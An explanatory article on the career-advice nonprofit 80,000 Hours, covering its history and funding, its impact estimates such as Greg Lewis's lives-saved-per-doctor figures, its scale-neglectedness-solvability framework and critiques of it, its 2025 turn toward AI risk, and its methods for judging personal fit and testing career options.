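# 80,000 Hours and choosing a career by expected impact

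## What 80,000 Hours does and how it measures a career's effect

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that studies which careers do the most good and offers its advice for free. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011. It developed alongside effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to benefit others as much as possible, and act on what they find. The name refers to the length of a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). In *Why read this guide?*, the introduction to the organisation's career guide, Todd reckons that even a 1% improvement in a person's career would justify as many as 800 hours of planning, or 20 weeks of full-time work.

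### History, funding and audience

The idea came out of global health. As an Oxford undergraduate, Todd heard the ethicist Toby Ord discuss hundreds of studies on the cost of saving a life in different countries. Experts in the field estimate that the best charities are around 100 times as cost-effective as the average one, while members of the public guess that the best are about 50% better. Todd suspected that careers differ just as widely, a claim that needs its own evidence. MacAskill, then a doctoral student in philosophy, was asking similar questions, and in 2011 the two gave a lecture on their early answers. Five of the thirty or so people in the audience changed their career plans, and several asked them to start an organisation.

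80,000 Hours began as a part-time project that year, hired full-time staff in 2012 and went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator in 2015. Until April 2025 it belonged to the Effective Ventures group, alongside the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its staff of more than 50 write the guide and reviews of particular problems and jobs, make a podcast and videos, run a job board, and advise people one to one. By early 2026 the website had had over 10 million readers and the advisers had helped more than 7,500 people. Over 3,000 people had reported a significant change of plan that they expected to do more good, though this figure does not measure how much good they went on to do.

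The advice is for people who have a choice of careers and enough security to make helping others a main goal, mostly English speakers aged 18 to 45. 80,000 Hours (2026) also looks for people with unusual ability, because it assumes that a few people account for much of the impact in the areas that matter most. Since early 2025, it has treated the risks of advanced AI as the main such area.

Philanthropists pay for all this. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, they had given about £45 million by January 2026, including over £20 million through Coefficient Giving. That grantmaker's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Smaller donors include 80,000 Hours' own staff and, before 2017, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

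Todd first published the guide as a book in 2016. 80,000 Hours followed it with a twelve-part online edition, *Find a fulfilling career that does good*. The recording of the second part, *Can one person make a difference?*, dates from September 2023. Penguin Random House is the publisher of Todd's revised 2026 book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career that Does Good*. It has more for people changing careers midway, and more on which skills will keep their value as AI spreads.

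### Expected, marginal and counterfactual impact

In the current version of that second part, 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?*, Todd defines a person's positive impact by the number of people whose lives they improve, how much they improve them, and how long the effects last. These multiply together. Nobody choosing a career knows the quantities in advance, though, so the method works with expected impact: the good an option would do in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome. If outcome *i* has probability $p_i$ and does an amount of good $v_i$, the expected impact is

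$$\sum_i p_i v_i$$

A rescue with a 10% chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of ten lives saved, and so does one with a 20% chance of saving 50. 80,000 Hours gives these examples in *Expected value*, where it calls the calculation a theoretical ideal. It makes few explicit estimates in its own work, because one bad model or missing factor can make the result far too optimistic. It mostly uses rules of thumb in place of the calculation. Russ Roberts, the economist who interviewed Todd on the podcast EconTalk (2026), praised the attempt to quantify impact but objected that such an approach tends to favour the kinds of good that can be measured.

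Marginal impact is the difference made by one more person or dollar, rather than the average effect of all those already at work. Counterfactual impact is the good that happens because someone takes a job, minus what would have happened if they had not. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and revives the patient with CPR, but damages the patient's spine. The patient would have recovered fully in the paramedics' care, so although the bystander visibly saved a life, their counterfactual impact was the spinal injury.

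### How many lives a doctor saves

Todd estimated on EconTalk that a doctor in the UK saves about one life for every ten years of work. The estimate comes from Greg Lewis, a British doctor and early reader of 80,000 Hours, who has calculated it more than once.

Lewis starts with medicine as a whole in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)*. British life expectancy has risen from about 40 to about 80 since the 1800s, mostly because of better food, sanitation, safer work and greater wealth. Deaths from tuberculosis fell by about 80% before doctors had an effective drug for it. For medicine's share, Lewis used an estimate by the researchers John Bunker, Howard Frazier and Frederick Mosteller, who combined trial results for the most important treatments with how often doctors use them. They credited medical care with about five years of a thirty-year gain in life expectancy,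 plus another five years of relief from poor health.

Lewis counts in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, so averting one is roughly the same as gaining a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Five extra years of life count as 5 DALYs averted, and the five years of relief count as 1.25, using a weighting of 0.25 that Lewis admits he estimated by eye. That gives 6.25 per person, or 6,250 per thousand people. Britain has about three doctors per thousand people, so each doctor's share is about 2,100 DALYs. If 30 DALYs count as one "life saved", that is about 70 lives.

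Lewis thinks 70 is too high. One reason he does not mention is that the 6.25 DALYs build up over an eighty-year life, while a medical career lasts about forty years, so two generations of doctors should split them. That alone would lower the average to 35. This correction does not affect the later steps, because the next one starts from other data.

An average is in any case the wrong number for someone deciding whether to apply to medical school. When Lewis left clinical practice, his colleagues took over the most important things he would have done and dropped the least important things on their own lists. What patients lost was the work at the bottom of those lists. To put a figure on it, in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, Lewis plotted each country's burden of ill health against its supply of doctors and fitted a curve:

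$$\text{DALYs per 100,000 people} = \frac{500{,}000}{8.96 + D} + 25{,}060$$

Here *D* is the number of doctors per 100,000 people. (Lewis's footnote has 50,000 in the numerator, evidently a misprint, since only 500,000 reproduces his results.) The curve drops steeply at first and is nearly flat at the number of doctors found in rich countries. With 300 doctors, about the British level, it gives 26,678 DALYs a year, and with 301 it gives 26,673. That difference of five DALYs a year adds up to 200 over forty years, or about seven lives.

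Rich countries can afford more doctors and are healthier for other reasons too, so some of that slope has nothing to do with doctors. For a master's dissertation, Lewis ran a regression that controlled for wealth, education, sanitation and inequality. The apparent effect of an extra doctor fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant, which means the data are consistent with no effect. Lewis took the estimate at face value anyway. It implies that an extra doctor averts 2.5 DALYs a year, or 100 over a career, which is equivalent to saving a little over three lives and is the source of Todd's figure of one life per decade.

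Lewis then goes further down. Nurses, laboratory staff and everyone else in the health service deserve some of the credit, so he would divide by at least two. Medical schools also have a more or less fixed number of places. In 2014, by the estimate in 80,000 Hours' *Medical careers*, some 21,200 people applied for 6,820 places in the UK. An applicant who stays away leaves a place that somebody else fills, and the applicant who gets in mostly raises the average quality of the intake a little. Lewis would divide by at least two again. His closing guess is around one DALY a year and one or two lives in a whole career. (Two halvings of 2.5 actually give 0.6 a year, and just under one life.)

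Todd's guide lists the shared credit and the medical school place among the reasons the figure is low, then gives 100 healthy years as the result of combining everything. In Lewis's series, which is Todd's source, 100 is the figure before either of those corrections. If Todd applied them, his estimate would be closer to one life saved every twenty to forty years.

Todd calls the estimate uncertain to within an order of magnitude, and thinks the truth is unlikely to be more than ten times higher but could be a lot lower. The estimate's history is a better guide to how far to trust it. Lewis (2015), in *How many lives does a doctor save?*, put the marginal doctor at 760 QALYs, about 25 lives, with a 95% confidence interval of 600 to 920. The present figure of 100 QALYs is far below that interval, which covered the spread between a few rough methods but missed most of their flaws. Lewis expects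 better analysis to lower the number again. The claim that one more doctor in a rich country adds much less than the average doctor looks solid, but it is still uncertain whether that doctor saves three lives or one.

The British estimate also applies only to adding one doctor to the number Britain already has. Using the same approach, 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)* estimates that an extra doctor averts 14 DALYs a year in India, 62 in Kenya and 141 in Burundi, though these figures are less certain than the British one. If everyone who read Lewis gave up on medicine, an additional British doctor would matter much more.

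The discount for whoever would otherwise have taken the job is the hardest part to estimate. Todd wrote that portion of the 2015 analysis, and argued from labour economics that ten new people willing to be doctors would lead to about six extra posts and displace four doctors. Since the displaced four should be the weakest, he thought the gain in quality might cancel the discount. Later that year he published a correction, 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). In its early days the organisation had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. Todd now pointed out that an employer who loses its first choice may hire nobody, or somebody much worse, and that the displaced candidate does some good elsewhere. He apologised because he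 worried that the argument had put people off jobs in effective organisations. Medicine is one of the fields where a large discount is easiest to defend, because many qualified applicants are waiting for places.

### David Nalin and the exceptional career

By 1968 doctors knew that a solution of glucose and salt, given through a drip or feeding tube, could prevent death from cholera, but drips are scarce in refugee camps. David Nalin, an American physiologist working in a camp near the border of Bangladesh and Burma, showed that patients who drank the solution at the right strength and rate did almost as well. Todd uses an estimate that oral rehydration therapy has since saved over 50 million lives.

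Todd limits Nalin's counterfactual impact to the lives saved by having the treatment sooner, since somebody else would have found it eventually. He spreads the 50 million lives saved by the treatment over 40 years, which makes 1.25 million a year, and supposes that Nalin brought it forward by five months. Five months at that rate is about 520,000 lives, more than 100,000 times Todd's figure for an ordinary doctor.

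Todd says the five months are a guess and that the result could be off by a factor of ten. Nalin also had colleagues, and a reader commenting on an earlier edition of the chapter, 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference*, objected that a large team had developed the therapy, including the reader's grandfather-in-law. Lewis cut the doctor's figure to allow for nurses, and Nalin's should be cut similarly. Dividing it by ten for the guess and by ten again for the team still leaves 5,000 lives, so the comparison easily holds.

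But Todd picked Nalin because Nalin succeeded, and a student choosing between clinical practice and research needs to know the expected impact, which accounts for the chance of failure. If the odds of matching Nalin were one in 10,000, to use an invented figure, research would save about 50 lives in expectation, far more than clinical practice. At one in a million, also invented, it would save half a life. Lewis thinks the real calculation is too complicated to do easily. He still favours research, because one advance can improve the work of every clinician. He reckons that if the developers of the polio vaccines brought them forward by even a week, they spared thousands of children from paralysis.

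### Earning to give

A doctor can also do good by donating part of their salary. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, and Lewis nearly built his career on it. In his first year as a junior doctor he gave away around £10,000, half of it to global health charities. That half was worth about $8,000, enough to save 1.6 lives at roughly $5,000 per life, a figure he took from the charity evaluator GiveWell. His clinical work that year saved about a tenth of a life, based on the generous estimate of 2.5 DALYs.

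Todd's example of earning to give is Fred Mulder, who as a student at Oxford thought he would make a bad social worker. Mulder spent his graduate stipend on a chest of Picasso prints he found in Paris and sold them at a profit. He became an art dealer, gave to charity for decades, and set up a network to encourage others to give. The Frederick Mulder Foundation is also one of 80,000 Hours' donors. Todd would not recommend earning to give through a harmful job. His online guide listed earning to give as one of five routes, alongside research, government and policy, communications and community-building, and building organisations. Lewis planned to choose a lucrative medical specialty and donate. Instead, he left clinical medicine to work on preventing pandemics, which he expects to do more good than his donations would have.

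## Choosing a problem to work on: scale, neglectedness and solvability

When Lewis left clinical medicine for pandemic prevention, he changed the problem he was working on. Todd thinks the choice of problem usually matters more to a person's impact than anything else about their career. In 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, he estimates that someone working on the best global health programmes has about 100 times the impact of someone working on a typical social issue in the US. A factor of 20 comes from helping people who are about 20 times poorer, and a factor of five from choosing the best treatments. Saving a life can also cost much less in global health. Britain's National Health Service will pay over $1 million to save a life, while GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000.

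### The formula and the scores

Trials can settle which of two treatments is better value, but nobody can run a trial on preventing nuclear war. For problems like that, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the marginal impact of a person or dollar into three ratios:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person or dollar}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}}}_{\text{solvability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra person or dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

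Scale is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the problem. Solvability is the expected share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve, and neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go towards it. The three are defined so that multiplying them gives the good done per extra person or dollar. Coefficient Giving developed the framework. 80,000 Hours scored solvability qualitatively until it adopted the doubling definition, with help from Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

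Problems differ so much on these measures that 80,000 Hours scores them logarithmically. Two points mean a factor of ten, so a user adds the scores instead of multiplying the quantities. These are some of the rows:

| Score | Scale: solving the problem is worth | Neglectedness: current effort per year | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% less risk of extinction | | |
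| 12 | 0.1% less risk, or 100 million QALYs a year | $100,000, or 1 worker | |
| 8 | 0.001% less risk, or 1 million QALYs a year | $10 million, or 100 workers | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% less risk, or 100,000 QALYs a year | $100 million, or 1,000 workers | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% less risk, or 10,000 QALYs a year | $1 billion, or 10,000 workers | 1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% less risk, or 100 QALYs a year | $100 billion, or 1 million workers | 0.01% |

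Neglectedness covers only direct effort, meaning people and money deliberately aimed at the problem. A lot of ordinary biomedical research helps against ageing, for example, without counting as work on ageing. That should show up as a lower solvability score, because doubling the small direct effort adds little to what everyone else is doing already. If money and staff give different neglectedness scores, the user takes the lower one. (80,000 Hours illustrates this with a problem that has $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff, and scores it 4. By its own rubric the answer is 2.)

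Neglect is a good sign only if other people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. Todd said on EconTalk that the most neglected issues lie outside the market. Future generations and farmed animals, for example, can't pay anyone to help them.

### A worked score

Suppose that solving a group of diseases would save 100 million QALYs a year, which gives a scale score of 12. A thousand people work on the problem, which gives a neglectedness score of 6, and doubling their number would solve 1% of it, which gives a solvability score of 4. The total is 22. In 80,000 Hours' conversion table, a total of 20 means that one extra person saves 100 QALYs a year, and 24 means 10,000, so 22 means 1,000.

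Calculating the figure directly gives the same result. One percent of 100 million QALYs is 1 million, and gaining that takes 1,000 extra people, so each accounts for 1,000 QALYs a year. That is 400 times Lewis's figure for an additional British doctor. However, 80,000 Hours advises against relying on the converted figures and uses the scores mainly to compare problems.

Narrowing the problem to one disease that causes a tenth of the ill health and occupies a tenth of the staff lowers scale to 10 and raises neglectedness to 8, so the total is still 22. Narrowing raises the total only if the smaller problem is a better opportunity than the rest. If only ten of the thousand people work on this disease, neglectedness is 10 and the total is 24. (1% of 10 million QALYs is 100,000, or 10,000 for each of ten extra people.) Malaria outscores global health as a whole for a similar reason. A careless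 user could count only the ten people working on this disease but keep the scale of the whole group, and get a total of 26, which overstates the impact tenfold. 80,000 Hours warns that someone with a motive could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking when two totals differ by 4 or more, and treats a gap of 3 or less as a close call. The two points gained by narrowing the disease group are therefore within the range of a close call. 80,000 Hours also doubts very large gaps. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 scores put AI risk more than a thousand times above health in developing countries, the lowest-rated of ten areas. Some scores imply differences of 10,000 times, which 80,000 Hours does not believe, because an extreme score may be a mistake and work that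 looks unimportant today may turn out to be useful in unforeseen ways. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact* suggests acting as if the spread were nearer 1,000, a figure based on judgement rather than another calculation. 80,000 Hours also says that its yardsticks for scale don't fully reflect its current thinking.

### Future generations and the scale score

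Those yardsticks contain the largest value judgement in the method. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% scores 12, the same as saving 100 million QALYs every year, which is roughly what a cure for cancer would do. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the cut in risk saves 8 million lives in expectation, or 240 million QALYs at Lewis's 30 QALYs per life. The cancer cure would save that many QALYs in under three years, and about 20 times as many over 50 years. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore take two or three points off every score in the extinction column.

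Todd would add points instead, because he accepts longtermism, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. He asks the reader to imagine leaving broken glass in a forest, where a child cuts their foot on it. The injury seems no less bad if it happens in 100 years. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and at one generation per century, 100 million years would hold a million generations. Taken literally, stakes a million times larger would add 12 points to a score that counted only the present generation. The rubric does not go nearly that far. 80,000 Hours describes its exchange rates as considered judgement calls, says the reasoning is hard to make explicit, and invites readers with other values to substitute their own. Roberts doubts that anyone can rank such different problems.

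Longtermism also changes how disasters rank. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be only about 1% worse for the present generation than one that killed 99% of people, but it would also rule out every later generation. Todd therefore ranks engineered pandemics, which he thinks could kill over 90% of the population, above climate change. The worst cases in the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change involve 6°C of warming, which would do enormous damage but leave most of the Earth habitable.

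### Disputes over the three factors

An essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum argues in *Against neglectedness* that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The percentage increase in resources cancels out of the formula, so it can't affect the answer, and calculating it for a problem nobody works on means dividing by zero. Neglectedness is really a proxy for diminishing returns, since the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. The essayist thinks the rate at which returns diminish varies a lot between fields. A vaccine does no good until it works, so the last stretch of research is worth as much as the first. Crowded fields can also miss their best options. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, the essayist counted four that seemed to focus on factory farming. Yet 80,000 Hours listed the US government's $8 billion a year of climate spending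 as an argument against working on climate change. The essayist finds it hard to imagine an entrepreneur avoiding an industry because a lot of money was going into it, though an entrepreneur might if the money were going to competitors.

Commenters defended the formula as a practical tool, because estimating the good done per dollar directly is very hard and counting staff and budgets is much easier. One pointed out that returns diminish even if people pick their projects at random, because the more people there are, the more likely it is that someone has already taken the best one. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that the personal fit score can change a comparison by a factor of up to 100, and that overall they already saw a smaller gap between AI safety and climate change than the raw scores imply.

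Another commenter found a real flaw in the arithmetic. Solvability averages the returns over a whole doubling, so it understates the effect of the first extra dollar. In the commenter's example of cash transfers to a poor village, the formula gives 2.5 units of benefit when the true gain is 3. That error changes the score by less than 0.2 points, so it hardly matters. The cancelling is harmless too, provided that whoever scores solvability thinks carefully about what a doubling would achieve from the present level. If they give every problem much the same solvability score, neglectedness determines far more of the ranking.

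It may even be correct to give most problems much the same solvability score. The solvability rubric covers a 10,000-fold range, but another forum essay, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that the real range is about 100-fold. It mainly assumes that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of resources solves a similar share of the problem. If a doubling typically solves 10% of a problem, a problem ten times more solvable would be fully solved after one doubling, and such problems are rare. A problem ten times less solvable would need about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, before anyone could expect to solve 10% of it. The essay suggests that humanity could do better than that even at starting a Mars colony.

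The author allows for exceptions, such as teleportation, which may be physically impossible and which nobody knows how to start working on. Readers added others. Increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to get the world a COVID vaccine, whereas increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal. One reader considered adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors but rejected it because it was so neglected that there were no organisations to give to. For more ordinary problems, the argument looks right to within a factor of about ten. Solvability would then separate most problems by at most 4 points, compared with 12 for neglectedness and 16 for scale. The ranking would depend heavily on logarithmic returns, which 80,000 Hours also assumes.

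Another error is to average scores when a quantity is uncertain, which underrates long shots. St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, considers a quantity that has a 10% chance of being 1 billion and a 90% chance of being 1 million. Its expected value is about 100 million, but the probability-weighted average of the two scores is the score for about 2 million. St Jules puts the difference at roughly two points, but at two points per factor of ten it is 3.4, which is more than 80,000 Hours' margin for a close call.

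Correlation between the factors can have the opposite effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a problem is equally likely to be worth 1 billion QALYs, of which doubling the effort would gain 0.1%, or 10 million QALYs, of which it would gain 10%. The gain is 1 million QALYs in both cases. Multiplying the average scale by the average solvability gives about 25 million, an overestimate of nearly three points. St Jules suggests that AI could be an example, since more powerful systems would raise the stakes and might also be harder to make safe. Todd agrees that the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be less solvable.

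The remedy for these errors is to multiply the factors in each scenario, average the products, and only then convert the average to a score. When commenters asked for an organisation that had made a wrong decision because of the errors, St Jules couldn't name one, and was more worried about analyses by individuals.

### The shift to AI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In March 2025 its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would focus on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can. Bowerman thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so there was still a chance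 to influence them, and 80,000 Hours could steer more people into that work. It would keep its existing articles on other problems online but rarely publish new ones. About 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, and staff now planned to raise that share to about 80%.

Some objectors were worried about AI themselves. One commenter on the 80,000 Hours announcement worked on AI full-time but thought there was too much uncertainty for a central organisation to back a single cause. The commenter cited a survey in which most people in effective altruism did not put existential risk first, and about 30% said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their own top cause. Student organisers at the University of Chicago had been sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for general career advice and expected to stop. Several people asked for a separate AI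 organisation that would leave the old one intact. Staff answered that a new site would need time to build an audience, that the existing site didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was, and that groups such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers could advise on other causes. They accepted that they might lose some of their audience.

Another commenter challenged the evidence. Bowerman had cited forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus of when an AI would pass a few tests, including exam-style benchmarks and assembling a model car. A system could pass them all and still be unable to replace most office workers. 80,000 Hours conceded that the Metaculus question was a mediocre proxy and said it had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved.

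People also disagreed about whether the new focus depends on longtermism. Extinction would kill everyone alive, so nobody needs a theory about future generations to want to prevent it. Critics argued only that, if just the present counts, an extra person or dollar might do more good in global health or animal welfare. Todd has since done a calculation that excludes future generations. If 10,000 people could together lower the risk from AI by 1 percentage point, they would save 80 million lives in expectation, or 8,000 each. He reckons that is perhaps 20 times what one person could save by earning to give for global health. But the 1-point reduction is a guess, and the advantage disappears if the reduction is only 0.05 points.

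untanglerfish, a forum user, asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level. Bowerman's announcement had promised to look for signs that the strategy was failing, but it set no thresholds. Someone else complained that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the search for the best cause finished. Koehler, who works there, replied that every organisation has to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. She had already told another critic that slow progress in AI would probably hurt the organisation's impact but be better for the world. AI has not slowed down since, so the bet on timing looks better than it did. That doesn't settle how large the risks are, or how much an extra person can reduce them.

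In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list and called the focus on AI "a significant bet". By 2026 Todd ranked three problems almost equal first: loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. After those he recommended great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change.

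Neglectedness accounts for much of that order. Todd estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to act as intended and limiting the damage if they don't. Millions work on climate change or global health. Counting only government and grant money, he puts spending at roughly $100 billion a year for climate change and $1 billion for alignment and control. On the rubric, climate change therefore scores 0 for neglectedness and alignment and control scores 4, a hundredfold difference. The AI headcount alone would score 6, but the rule is to take the lower score. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a count of a few thousand people for a wider set of AI risks, which is still far fewer than work on climate change or global health.

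A problem's score will fall as more people work on it. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Todd is looking for problems that sound equally strange today. His candidates include the moral status of digital minds, which only a handful of people study. 80,000 Hours suggests that its community spread out, with perhaps half working on the top problems, 30% on the next tier, and the rest on thirty or more others. Todd would also choose an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem over a mediocre one on a top problem.

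## Choosing a job: scoring options, judging personal fit and deciding

Two jobs that address the same problem can differ in almost everything else. To compare them, 80,000 Hours uses a second formula, which an EA Forum entry on the organisation's career framework describes as three factors added together and multiplied by a fourth:

$$(\text{role impact} + \text{career capital} + \text{supportive conditions}) \times \text{personal fit}$$

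Role impact is the opportunity a job gives a typical holder to do good. It depends on how pressing the problem is, which the problem scores estimate, and on how much the holder can contribute through their work, donations or public influence. Career capital is the skills, connections, credentials and savings that help someone do more good later. Supportive conditions are features of a job that make it satisfying and sustainable, such as engaging work, good colleagues and sufficient pay. Personal fit is how well a person can expect to do in the job over the long term, compared with others who do it.

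80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job* multiplies a job's other scores by personal fit because someone who is twice as good at a job should have about twice the impact in it. People who do good work also gain better contacts and credentials, so fit raises career capital too. Multiplying makes less sense for supportive conditions, because being good at a job makes it more enjoyable but doesn't affect things like the length of the commute.

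The first three factors don't always deserve equal weight. Early in a career, 80,000 Hours puts career capital ahead of role impact, because people then have many good ways to invest in themselves and many years left to use the results. Late in a career, immediate impact matters more. For people who are unsure about their direction, flexible career capital, which is useful in many roles, is better than the kind that helps with only one plan. Savings are the most flexible kind. 80,000 Hours recommends saving enough to live on for at least six months, and says that 12 to 18 months' worth makes a major career change possible.

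The list of factors has changed over the years. 80,000 Hours' *Framework worksheet* includes exploration value, or how much a job would teach someone about which career suits them. The organisation later dropped this factor from the main framework because it was confusing, but kept the advice to try things out. For people who work closely with others in a community, it has added relative fit, their ability compared with other members, and community capital, their effect on the group's influence and ability to coordinate.

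### From a list of options to a test

The process in 80,000 Hours' *How to make tough career decisions* starts with the user stating exactly what they have to decide and by when. They then write down four to seven priorities, usually more specific versions of the factors above. These should include their least noble motives, because they won't stick to a path chosen without considering those motives.

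Next, users look for more options. Some research suggests that considering even one extra option leaves people more satisfied with the outcome. Users can work backwards from a long-term goal, work forwards from available openings, or ask what they would do if all their current favourites were impossible.

After roughly ranking the options, the user lists the information most likely to change the ranking. 80,000 Hours finds that people often get stuck on big questions they can't settle, when asking "Could I get this job?" would be more useful. It describes an academic who had spent some time wondering where to take a year's sabbatical but hadn't thought of visiting the first choice for a week.

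To answer such questions, the user climbs a ladder of tests, starting with the cheapest. The version in 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* runs roughly as follows:

1. Read about the field for two to five hours.
2. Talk to someone who works in it, and to a friend for an outside view (two hours each).
3. Talk to three more people in the field and read a book or two (20 hours).
4. Spend one to four weeks on a project, such as volunteering or applying for jobs.
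5. Take a trial position, internship or course lasting two months to two years.

People often want to start with one of the more demanding tests. For example, someone curious about economics might apply for a master's degree when reading a textbook would tell them a lot. A person using this method stops testing when their best guess about which option is best stops changing, or when they run out of time. They may still feel very unsure then, which 80,000 Hours considers normal.

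Lynette Bye, a coach who wondered about becoming a journalist in 2023, tested the idea in increasingly demanding steps. Bye read a career profile, talked to journalists at a conference, then tried to draft a blog post every day for a week and failed. This was a poor test, because blogging differs too much from journalism. Drafting a piece from the headline of a short published article, then comparing the two, would have been closer to the job. Bye next sent pitches to news outlets and heard nothing, which was weak evidence, since even established freelancers get replies only about 20% of the time. Bye enjoyed writing the pitches, but learned in the process that other people had already published every one of the ideas. The next step was to apply for a journalism fellowship, which set its own work tests.

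Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher Bye quotes, orders the parts of a project by how much they reveal per hour, so the quickest part doesn't always come first. Suppose an easy part takes half an hour and has a 10% chance of failing, while a hard part takes four hours and has a 60% chance of failing. If either failure would end the project, starting with the easy part saves an expected 24 minutes, and starting with the hard part saves 18. If the hard part took only two hours, it should come first. By the same logic, someone whose main doubt is whether anyone would hire them should apply for a job before reading two books about it.

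### How much personal fit matters

Most of these tests are ways of estimating fit. On the rubric for comparing problems, a person with no relevant skills or no motivation scores 0 for fit, a reasonable match scores 2 and a potential world leader scores 4. The gap between 0 and 4 represents a hundredfold difference, which is enough to overturn most rankings of problems. In support of this range, 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. But few people face the full range, because hardly anyone has to choose between a field they could lead and one where they would be useless.

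The evidence supports such large gaps in some fields but not in ordinary jobs. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), which summarises a research review by Todd and Max Daniel of Coefficient Giving, reports that the top 10% of workers in many regular jobs produce about a quarter of all output. Each of them therefore produces about three times as much as each of the others. Start-ups are at the other extreme. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people* reports that 0.5% of the companies funded by Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. The current career guide cites a study of leaders in various fields, in which the top 10% made about half of the contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. On average, a member of the top tenth therefore contributed about 17 times as much as a member of the bottom half.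 The study's own figure of 100 compares the most productive person with the least productive, and a gap that large is much easier to reach than a 100-fold gap with the median.

Differences in success can also exaggerate differences in the quality of the work. Commenters on Daniel and Todd's review pointed out that almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, even if it is nearly as good as the best, whereas a local landscaping company does fine without the world's best landscaper. Citations can exaggerate differences in the same way. If a funder backs the second-best scientist in a field, the work is probably not much worse than the best scientist's would be, and the best scientist can still build on it.

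Todd argues that large gaps between people's output arise when output is the product of several abilities, such as intelligence and effort. One commenter simulated two abilities distributed like IQ scores and found that the top 1% produced only 1.6% of the total output. The gaps become large when a task has many steps that all have to go right. With fifty steps, someone who gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds about 15 times as often as someone who gets each step right 90% of the time.

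Only the predictable part of these differences matters when choosing a career. Lottery results, for example, are extremely unequal but unpredictable. The clearest evidence of predictable differences comes from science. Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, predict later publications, and early results predict lifetime publications even after allowing for luck. Todd concludes that moving from the 80th percentile of such a field to the 90th or 95th could make someone's expected output several times higher, but this requires a very unequal field. In a log-normal distribution where the top 1% produce about 9.5% of the total, someone at the 95th percentile produces only 2.2 times as much as someone at the 80th.

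### Predicting who will do well

Employers have strong reasons to predict job performance, but they are still bad at it. The career guide reproduces the results of a 2022 meta-analysis of their selection tests. Structured interviews, in which the interviewer rates every candidate against set traits, had the highest correlation with job performance, at 0.42. The correlation was 0.33 for short samples of the work, 0.24 for questionnaires that match interests to occupations, 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience. If scores and performance are normally distributed, a test with a correlation of 0.42 identifies the better of two random applicants about 64% of the time.

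Older reviews rated the tests as better predictors of job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, trace the difference to flawed corrections for range restriction, which occurs when a group of applicants or employees varies less than the whole population. The studies cover only the first couple of years in a job, and long-term performance is probably harder to predict. Performance also depends partly on the workplace. For example, star investment analysts who moved to another firm tended to fall in the industry rankings.

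Still, these tests compare candidates for the same job, while someone choosing a career needs to know which of several jobs would suit them best. A student may have no idea whether they would be among the best third of nurses, yet be fairly sure they would make a better nurse than accountant. The meta-analysis doesn't measure how well people can compare jobs for themselves in this way.

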